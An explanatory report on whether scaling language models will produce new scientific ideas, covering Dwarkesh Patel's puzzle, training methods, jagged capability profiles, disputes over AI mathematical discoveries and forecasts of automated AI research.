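# Will scaling AI models produce new scientific ideas? The debate over the uneven shape of AI ability

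## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and mathematical arguments after training on very large collections of human writing. The leading models, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now match or beat people on many exams, programming tests and mathematics competitions. They reached this level as their makers used more and more computation on them.

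Researchers disagree about whether we should expect a larger model to have new scientific ideas if a smaller one already does as well as people on many tasks. Inferring research ability from test results is fairly safe for people: a student who does well in every physics exam is more likely to do well in physics research than one who fails them all. For models, the inference depends on whether abilities that go together in people also go together in machines, which we cannot learn by studying people.

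### Patel's puzzle and Brockman's claim

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the question well known. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview from August 2023, he said that models had memorised nearly all human knowledge but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure there. Amodei agreed that there had been no "big" discoveries and admitted that he had no real answer. He guessed that discovery takes both knowledge and a fairly high level of skill, that the models had only the knowledge, and that scaling would raise the skill. He singled out biology, where discovery requires knowing a great many things, as a field in which models were "just on the cusp".

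Eighteen months later the economist Tyler Cowen returned to the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025). In 2023 he had quipped that the models probably had made discoveries but nobody had asked them. By February 2025 he was less sure, and Patel told him that no one had given a good answer.

In April 2025, Patel discussed several answers in *Questions about the Future of AI*. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that people miss obvious connections too. Few English speakers notice that "vacation" comes from vacating the city until someone tells them, because they would have to think of both ideas at once and there are far too many pairs to try. Patel replied that people have still found many such connections while knowing far less than a model does. Another correspondent, Eric Schmidt (not the former head of Google), suspected that well-read people had already found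 the easy connections. Patel found this implausible because doubling the number of facts roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. But the number of possible connections doesn't show how many are worth anything, which weakens his argument. The essayist Gwern granted that major insights are rare by definition, but noted that tens of millions of people had by then made serious use of chatbots.

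In the same month, on 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two "reasoning" models, which write out a long working before they answer. According to Kahn's *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent* (2025), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists were calling these the first models to produce "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". Brockman was passing on other people's praise for a product his company was launching that day, and in that statement he named neither a scientist nor an idea. Two months later, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary on the claim, still found no case of a language model turning its training data into a new concept. For comparison, it cited August Kekulé, whose daydream of a snake biting its tail led him to the ring structure of benzene.

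The premise of Patel's puzzle is now out of date. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* still stated that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where the work is a search through a predetermined space. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. By August, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was treating novel discoveries by language models as an established fact in *How much has discovery accelerated?* and asking only how much the models had sped up discovery. Patel now asks whether a system that discovers new proofs counts as generally intelligent. The remaining dispute is over how new the discoveries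 are and which part of the models' development led to them.

### How developers make a language model

Pre-training comes first. Software cuts a huge stock of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program compares this with the token that really came next. The measure of error, called the loss, is an average over all N positions:

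loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one that it gave 1/100 adds about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the loss a little smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Amodei explained to Patel why a task as simple as predicting text teaches a model so much. To predict what follows "two plus two equals", a model has to get the sum right. To continue a story in which Mary puts something in a room and Chuck takes it away behind her back, it has to keep track of what Mary believes. But the models learn from human text, and in Limitless' 2025 interview *Dwarkesh Patel*, Patel described them as "fitting the mold of human thought". Much of the doubt about their originality starts from the fact that pre-training rewards a model for matching what somebody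 already wrote.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers give the pre-trained model a problem and a verifier, which is any procedure that checks a proposed result, such as a stored answer, a set of tests for code, or a proof checker. The model makes many attempts, the verifier checks each one, and the training program raises the probability of the choices that led to successful attempts. The model can therefore learn to find solutions that nobody has written down. METR offers this change in training as one possible explanation for why the discoveries began when they did. Patel had already asked in 2025 how much practice on checkable problems helps elsewhere, and whether the method can work at all where no verifier exists.

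(Companies add further stages, such as training on people's ratings of answers. These matter less for the present question.)

### Four things called scaling

Scaling means using more computation, which developers can do in four different places. The claim that "scaling alone" will bring new ideas means something different for each.

| Where the computation goes | What happens | What "scaling alone is enough" then means |
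| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | A larger model learns from more text | Ever better prediction of human text leads to ideas that no human wrote |
| Reinforcement learning | The model makes more attempts at checkable problems | Skill gained on those problems carries over to open questions |
| Thinking time per problem | The finished model reasons for longer before it answers | The idea is already within the model's reach and only takes a longer search |
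| Many agents at once | Many copies of the finished model work in parallel | A crowd of copies finds what a single copy would miss |

In 2023 "scaling" mostly referred to pre-training. Amodei told Patel that loss falls so regularly with added computation that researchers can sometimes predict it to several significant figures, but that it is much harder to predict when a particular ability will appear. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to predict than a given day. Reinforcement learning was still a small expense in early 2025, at around $1 million against hundreds of millions for the base model, according to Amodei as cited by Patel. Besides computation, it needs problems and verifiers, which somebody has to build. OpenAI said, Kahn reports, that o3 took about ten times as much computing power to train as its predecessor, o1, but that figure combines pre-training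 and reinforcement learning.

Longer thinking does not change the trained model. OpenAI (2025) describes o3-pro as a version of o3 designed to think longer. Patel was puzzled by how far this can go, noting that o3 at its highest setting wrote about 43 million words per task on one reasoning benchmark and that scores were still rising slowly at that length. Developers can go further by running many agents at once. OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents worked simultaneously for 88 hours in its September 2026 attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent.

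A result obtained that way is poor evidence about pre-training. It may show that scaling worked, but it does not by itself confirm a 2023 prediction that larger pre-trained models would start making discoveries. The first section of Patel's 2026 interview with Amodei is headed "What exactly are we scaling?", which is a fair question for anyone who uses the word.

### Capability profiles and jaggedness

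A capability profile is the pattern of a system's strengths and weaknesses across tasks, as opposed to its average score. For example, a pupil who scores 70 in both mathematics and English has the same average as one who scores 95 in mathematics and 45 in English, but a teacher would give them different advice because their profiles differ.

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities when measured against the human profile. A navigation app, for example, stores every street in Europe but will direct a car onto a flooded road. A driver who knew all those streets by heart would surely also notice the flood. The app seems uneven only because people expect the two abilities to come together, as they do in drivers, and a driver would seem just as uneven if the app were the standard.

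In 2023, Amodei told Patel that language models were like interns in most areas and savants in a few, and that they reached the human range at different times for different tasks. He had expected something closer to a single scale of intelligence. The individual gaps he listed are out of date (at the time, his models could barely prove simple theorems), but jaggedness refers to the overall unevenness of ability across tasks, which can persist while every score rises.

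### Four levels of novelty

People who argue about whether a model has had a "new idea" often mean different things by "new." The categories below are this report's own, not an established scale.

1. Retrieval of a known answer. In 1912 Albert Einstein needed a geometry of curved spaces for his theory of gravity. His friend Marcel Grossmann went to the literature and found that Bernhard Riemann and his successors had already worked it out.
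2. New application of known tools. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's mechanics to work out, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, where an unseen planet had to be. Astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.
3. New method. In 1983 Kary Mullis conceived the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times over. Biologists have since used it on countless questions that had nothing to do with his.
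4. New framework. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection changed what biologists took to need explaining, and what they would accept as an explanation.

The levels rank kinds of novelty, and work at a higher level is not always more difficult or more useful. The borders between levels are also not sharp. Mullis used enzymes and techniques that biochemists already had, so a strict judge might put him at level 2. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, has a grade for such borderline cases, "new combination", which falls between "new" and "incremental". A result can still count as "new" even if all its parts are classical.

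Patel's cure, found by connecting two known facts about a symptom, would be a level 2 discovery. RAND insisted on an idea that people can understand once it is explained and then build on, as with Darwin's and Einstein's ideas, which would put it at or near level 4. Andy Masley, a blogger who thinks language models obviously create new knowledge, makes a similar distinction. He thinks they can combine very distant pieces of existing knowledge, but doubts that their training allows them to form radically new concepts. These two views are compatible because they concern different levels of discovery.

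### Why experts dispute what counts as a discovery by an AI

Even when an AI model produces a correct and important result, it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the model. Many discoveries have followed very general prompts. For example, METR quotes Anthropic's account of how its Mythos Preview model found security flaws after a prompt that amounted to little more than "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". METR adds that such prompts can make it easy to overlook the expertise that people put into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

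The Navier–Stokes affair shows how much the choice of problem can matter. OpenAI said that it began its effort after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, had been resolved. According to Buckmaster's account, reported in The Pioneer, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had by then spent about a year on related questions with the help of several AI models, building on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. Even without any mathematical detail, a rumour that a problem is about to be solved is a good reason to direct 10,000 agents at that problem rather than another.

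*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels of AI autonomy, starting with an ordinary computational tool, and asks researchers to report a discovery's level of autonomy separately from its scientific significance. That would help, but as *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* observes, a determined sceptic can still maintain that people made all the joint human-AI discoveries and used the AI as a tool.

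Checking causes disputes of its own. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper and in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the result probably stands, but the computer did not check the proof given in the paper. OpenAI later claimed a result about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The mathematician Olga Holtz, quoted in *No. 025* (Torres, 2026), argues that Lean can establish that a proof is correct but cannot settle who deserves the credit.

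Judging whether an idea is new also requires searching the literature. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 problems that a database of Erdős's questions listed as open. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that for nine of them, Aletheia helped find an existing solution in an obscure paper. This is useful work at level 1, but without the reference it might easily have passed for level 2 or 3. Searches for precedent also have limits. In *What the Machine Invented*, "new" means that a search found no precedent. AI systems did the initial readings and literature searches, and the later mathematical review did not repeat every search. Unpublished work is even harder to rule out. According to Torres, the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun suspect that OpenAI's model drew on their private ChatGPT discussions of a problem it later solved, a suspicion that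 no search of journals could confirm or dismiss.

The speed of the announcements makes this worse. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, twenty-five leading mathematicians complained in an open letter of September 2026 that AI companies rush to publish solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite the earlier work behind them. Until someone does that work, people can know that a result is true but not which level it belongs to, sometimes for months.

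## The case that scaling will bring new scientific ideas

People who expect new ideas to come with scale seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their essays and forecasts, it has five premises:

1. More computation has made models better at almost every task that anyone has measured.
2. Sceptics have often named things that machines would never do, and machines have gone on to do many of them.
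3. Most discoveries combine ideas that already exist, and a model has met more ideas than any person could.
4. Copies of a model can work in parallel for as long as someone pays for the computers.
5. Originality improves along with the abilities that the tests measure.

The argument depends most on the last premise, which often goes unstated. If it is false, the other four could all be true and more computation might still give us only many assistants that know the scientific literature well but produce no new ideas.

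### More computation, higher scores

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped create reinforcement learning, made the classic argument for relying on computation. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers usually have a fixed amount of computing power for the length of a project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler program that can use the extra power soon overtakes the hand-crafted one.

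Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

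Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, calls the company "bitter lesson-pilled" in The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. He means that OpenAI has bet that building one model for all tasks is the best way to get a good model for any of them, including science.

Sutton wrote before chatbots, however, and made no forecast about them. He wanted machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Read strictly, that counts against pre-training, which fills a model with what people have already discovered, and in favour of reinforcement learning. All his examples also had a simple measure of success, such as winning a game or getting more words right, and nobody has such a simple measure for scientific ideas.

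For language models, the broadest evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is, so that it can compare models that took different tests. These are its scores for four leading models:

| Model | Date | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
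| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the rise was about 16 points a year, with no sign of a slowdown. But during those years developers not only used more computation but also found better algorithms and built new practice problems for reinforcement learning. The trend therefore shows that their combined efforts are working, and only indirectly supports the claim that computation is the cause.

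The rise was steeper on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's mathematics test, which contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of 43 problems (97.6%), according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguished the best models.

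The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch published a corrected problem set between them, in June 2026, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and the early models had scored nothing on those, their 5% would have been about 9% on a clean set, which hardly changes the comparison. A more serious limitation here is that someone chose each problem and already knew the answer. The test measures whether a model can reach a result that an expert has reached before, which is a large part of research but doesn't include deciding what to look for.

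### Things machines would never do

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* lists things that people believed a machine could never do, including learning from experience, using words properly and having a sense of humour. The last item is to "do something really new". Turing thought that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which could do only one narrow job.

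Machines have since learned from experience, and most chatbot users would agree that chatbots use words properly. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people change the standard when machines meet it. A century ago, he writes, the popular idea of intelligence included fast calculation and a good memory. Once computers had both, people began to reserve the word for things computers still couldn't do, such as conversation and recognising patterns. He adds that most tests of general intelligence in machines still focus on what computers couldn't do in 2021.

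The April 2026 statement that no AI had made a generally accepted mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains, held true for only a few weeks.

This is a good reason to distrust the word "never", but a weaker reason to expect any particular prediction to fail next, because people remember the predictions that failed and forget the ones that still hold. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* observes that language models have absorbed everything written about driving and still cannot drive a car. It is also unclear how many of the predictions failed because of scaling. Models became much better at mathematics after they grew, but also after developers started to train them on problems with checkable answers.

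### Recombining what people already know

Much of the optimism about science rests on the breadth of what a model has read. In a Noahpinion post about the golden age of science he expects, Smith argues that many scientific advances came from people who applied an insight from one field to another. This gets harder for human scientists as knowledge grows, because they need decades of training to reach the frontier of even one field, but a model can take in the literature of every field. Smith believes AI already combines mathematical results that no human would have thought to combine.

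He also gives an example from biology. OpenAI took an atlas of the mouse brain that records what happens to different cells when a gene stops working, and divided it among thousands of agents. Each agent examined one gene disruption, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. By OpenAI's own estimate, people would have needed several months to a year for comparable work. The company also said that the agents reproduced findings from human analyses and found further leads, which still need to be tested in experiments.

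Many scientific advances support the premise that new ideas are recombinations of old ones, including Einstein's use of Riemann's geometry and Mullis's polymerase chain reaction. Darwin arguably did the same when he combined what breeders knew about selection with what Thomas Malthus had written about population. But if Darwin's theory counts as a recombination, then nearly everything does, and the premise explains less than it seemed to. The hard part is then picking the right combination out of a vast number of useless ones, and wide reading makes that number larger.

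Some discoveries also needed something that was not in the literature. Smith expects AI to almost eliminate the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it, and mentions that Max Planck took a couple of years to explain the spectrum of light from hot bodies. But Planck's main obstacle was that he had to assume that energy comes in fixed amounts, which contradicted the physics he had learned. A colleague who was superb at mathematics would have sped up his calculations, but it is less clear that they would have proposed this assumption.

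### Researchers by the million

A new physicist takes decades to raise and train, but a company that has an AI that is good at research can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers on its current computers. The companies now employ thousands of researchers. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

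Every copy of a model is as able as the first, so copying also avoids a problem that Smith takes from the economists Ekerdt and Wu. They found that as the United States trained more researchers, it drew on less able people, and researchers' average ability fell by between 37% and 53%.

Copies of an AI system share the same training, so ten thousand of them may all try the same obvious idea. Chan and colleagues recognise that additional researchers can duplicate each other's work and that some research is difficult to divide. Smith leaves open whether a huge group of agents can solve a single problem much faster, but points out that they can at least work on many different problems. Copying also won't supply an ability that experts have and AI systems lack, so the estimate of several million researchers applies only once the systems do research at expert level, at about today's running costs.

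Companies are already willing to pay for much of this labour. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the company's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. They spent most of that time on jobs such as writing code and monitoring experiments, rather than on thinking up research.

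### Why the early models discovered so little

If all this is right, Patel's question from 2023 needs an answer, since the models of that time had already been trained on more text than any scientist has read. Scott Alexander's point that people also miss connections holds in science too. World maps had shown the matching coasts of Africa and South America for more than three centuries when Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912. Amodei gives a more recent example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes.

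These cases show that an overlooked connection doesn't prove a lack of ability. Patel's reply to Alexander still applies, though, since somebody did eventually make both connections. Amodei took the history of biology to suggest that discovery depends more on skill than on luck, because a small number of scientists make a large share of the important discoveries, often several each. If so, more skilful models should make more discoveries. That fits his 2023 guess that the models had the knowledge but lacked the skill.

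Gwern Branwen gave a different answer in *LLM Daydreaming*. He suggested that the models might have the necessary ability but never carry out the necessary search. A chatbot works on the question that a user gives it and then stops, whereas a scientist's mind keeps wandering, in the shower or even asleep, and now and then it comes across two things that belong together. Branwen proposed a loop that would make a model do the same:

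1. A program picks two pieces of knowledge at random from a large store.
2. The model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a hypothesis.
3. A second prompt makes the model act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where they can become ingredients for further combinations.

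The fourth step lets the loop go beyond pairs. If A and B give a useful idea, the program can later combine that idea with C. Each success therefore adds new material to combine, which could keep the supply of ideas from running out. Branwen cites a simple economic model by Charles Jones in which innovation continues steadily even though people take the easiest ideas first. The whole loop relies on ideas often being easier to judge than to come up with, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to make.

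The program would waste a lot of computation, since almost all pairs are worthless. Branwen calls this a "daydreaming tax" and gives two conflicting estimates, at most twenty times the normal amount of computation and about a hundred times. The true figure could be much higher. A store of one million concepts contains about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, going through all of them once would take 500 trillion tokens, nearly 4,000 times as many as OpenAI's agents produced in their attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem. The program could therefore try only a small sample.

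The critic's accuracy would matter at least as much as the cost. Suppose one pair in a million leads to a valuable idea, and the critic wrongly approves one in a thousand of the others. A million pairs would then produce one good idea among about a thousand bad ones. Branwen saw this danger and wondered whether an outside judge would have to review the ideas before the program saved them.

Branwen offered the loop as an illustration and reported no test of it. Google DeepMind's "co-scientist", in which several instances of its Gemini model generate, reflect on and improve hypotheses, does something similar to the middle two steps, judging by The Economist's description. The discoveries of 2026 don't confirm his diagnosis, because in the best-documented cases people pointed the models at a particular problem or program, and the models succeeded without daydreaming. Idle search might still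 find things nobody has thought to ask about, which was Branwen's main hope for it.

Branwen also considered an explanation less favorable to scaling, which is that a model can't learn from its own work as a scientist does, because its parameters normally stay fixed after training. He compared this to amnesia and knew of no one with that kind of amnesia who had produced anything major and new. If this is the obstacle, a larger model with fixed parameters would still face it.

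### What the laboratories predict

Amodei's forecasts are among the boldest. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that might achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also called for companies to slow down because, he said, progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes him as saying that models helping to build better models "is starting to happen across the industry".

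OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Over the preceding six months, they also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

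In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He says he came to this view reluctantly. The Economist reports his forecast without the probability, which makes him sound surer than he is.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious about dates. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" point to AI systems completing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Their main concern is the feedback loop that follows, in which better AI systems do more research, which produces better AI systems. Whether this loop speeds up or slows to a stop depends on r, the returns to research effort.

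A simplified model shows the threshold. Let A = E^r, where E is all the research effort so far and A is the efficiency of AI software. Once AI systems do all the research, they add effort at a rate proportional to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^(r−1), so it rises over time if r is greater than 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is less than 1.

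Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

They list several possible obstacles. Experiments need computing power, and the limited data suggest there would be no explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A training run can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. They also doubt how far learning from checkable attempts will extend, since progress in biology might depend on slower, noisier and more expensive real-world tests. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

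*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether AI progress would accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research. It also warned that new data might not settle the question, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Does originality lie on the same curve?

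The values of r come from a period when human researchers did most of the work, and those researchers came up with ideas as well as writing code. Applying the same values to AI workers means assuming that they would come up with ideas too. Forecasting discoveries from the Epoch index requires the same assumption. The index combines scores on tests with known answers, so it could keep rising even if originality did not. Researchers also dispute whether the scores reflect a single ability, and whether new abilities come with scale or only with training aimed at them.

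There is some direct evidence that ability gained on one kind of task carries over to others. A team led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on questions about protein folding. According to The Economist, the model also improved at spatial, scientific and general reasoning. This result is preliminary, and it concerns reasoning rather than original ideas. Chan and colleagues cite more relevant evidence that AI systems in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. A scientist with that judgement would waste less time but would still need ideas to judge.

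OpenAI's figures on its own researchers are harder to interpret. The company sorted what its coding agents wrote into six phases of research, the first of which is deciding what to work on. Every kind of use grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. The models may be bad at planning, or the researchers may prefer to keep the most interesting decisions for themselves. If the researchers are keeping those decisions, the small share is weak evidence of what the models could do.

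The discoveries of 2026, including the unit distance and Navier–Stokes results, followed years of rising scores, as proponents of scaling would expect. But they were in mathematics, where developers had also trained their models most heavily, and this training could also explain the timing. One person at an AI laboratory told The Economist that it is an "existential" question whether models with exceptional scientific ability will go on to develop general competence.

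Smith's version of the argument depends least on whether originality keeps rising with models' scores. He thinks models may never be much better than people at judgement and intuition, because people may already be close to the limit. But he thinks human-level judgement combined with a computer's memory and speed would still be enough to transform science, so originality would only have to reach the human level. He admits there are "some indications" that AI is improving more slowly at open-ended conceptual research than at other things. He also accepts that people may have to do this research for a long time, though he would bet against it.

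## The case that AI abilities have a different shape from human ones

Sceptics can accept most of what the proponents of scaling claim about computation, rising test scores and how cheaply models can be copied, but they reject the assumption that originality rises with test scores. We trust examinations as a guide to research ability because people who do well in them tend to be better researchers, and nobody has shown that this holds for machines.

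### From an exam score to a forecast

Suppose psychologists gave a test to a large group of people, later measured how good each of them was at research, and found a correlation of 0.6 between the two. (The figure is only an illustration. A correlation of 1 would let them predict research ability perfectly from the test, and a correlation of 0 would make the test useless for the purpose.) They express both measures in standard deviations, the usual unit for distance from the average. The best straight-line forecast for a member of the group is then:

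expected research ability = 0.6 × test score

Someone two standard deviations above average on the test, which means roughly the top 2%, should be about 1.2 above average in research.

Many people's research ability will be far from this forecast. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the research abilities of people with that test score scatter around 1.2 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. About 93% of them are better than average at research, but only about 16% are at least two standard deviations above average. The test would still help an admissions office, since 16% is seven times the share in the whole group.

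Now suppose a language model also scores 2. The 0.6 describes a group to which the model doesn't belong. For a test-taker from any other population, the formula has more terms:

expected research ability = mR + r × (sR ÷ sT) × (test score − mT)

Here mT and mR are the population's average test score and research ability, sT and sR are their spreads, and r is the correlation between them. For the human group, the averages are 0 and the spreads are 1, so the formula simplifies to the short one. For models, anyone can measure the average and spread of the test scores, but the other three numbers require a measure of research ability, which is in dispute.

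The answer could be almost anything, as these made-up populations show. All of them have spreads of 1 on the human scale.

| Population | Average test score | Average research ability | Correlation | Forecast for a test score of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Models whose test skill has no bearing on research | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models that lag in research | 2 | −1 | 0.6 | −1 |
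| Models that are better at research than at tests | 2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The models that lag in research are the easiest to misjudge. Their test scores and research ability are as closely correlated as they are in people, so a model with a higher score would usually be better at research too. But a forecast that used the human formula would overestimate the research ability of every one of these models by 2.2. So even if researchers find that models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, they can't infer from this how good the models are at research.

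The argument removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that models are bad at research. To show that, sceptics need evidence about the models themselves.

A test might work for people and fail for models. A student can't memorise every physics problem, so one who solves unfamiliar problems probably understands some physics. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026) that tests designed for people rely on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. She notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. She also describes a neural network from 2018 that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers.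 Doctors tend to put a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so the network could score well without learning as much about lesions as its accuracy suggested.

### How the idea of jaggedness developed

The word "jagged" entered the discussion with a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks, including coming up with ideas for a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. But on a business problem designed around what GPT-4 tended to get wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. The researchers described the frontier of the model's abilities as jagged because the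 consultants couldn't easily tell which kind of task they were facing.

According to Metz (2026) in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Karpathy wrote that AI models do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others, and that it isn't always obvious which is which. In people, he said, knowledge and problem-solving skills are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. He overstates the correlation, since plenty of adults write well but cannot do algebra. Still, the sceptics' argument depends on this comparison between AI and people.

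Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that people should plan for AI that stays uneven as it improves. Mollick has written about bottlenecks, where one task that AI does badly holds up a process it otherwise does well. Mitchell sees the central difference between people and AI in how skills go together: a person's skill at one kind of problem often predicts their skill at similar problems, but an AI's does not.

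The failures these writers collect are often funny. Metz describes a software engineer in Sri Lanka, Anuradha Weeraman, who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. He asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk. The Yale Review gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse with the added details.

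Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and described the problem as very fundamental. His opinion carries some weight because he also believes predicting text well requires understanding the world.

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. Untrained people can solve all of them, but the leading AI systems failed to master any. Chollet thinks AI has "a lot of different skills" rather than general intelligence. But examples of specific failures go out of date quickly. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 are already gone, and he expects companies to find and fix others.

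### Why the two profiles might differ

One possible cause is that models learn from what people write down, which leaves a lot out. Metz points out that the internet records what people do online but holds comparatively little about the physical world. Few people would bother to write that you need your car with you to have it repaired. The scientific record has gaps too. Journals print finished results far more often than failed attempts or the reasons a scientist gave up one question for another. A model trained on journals therefore gets many answers but relatively few of the decisions that led to them. If this is the main cause, more pre-training on the same kind of text won't help much.

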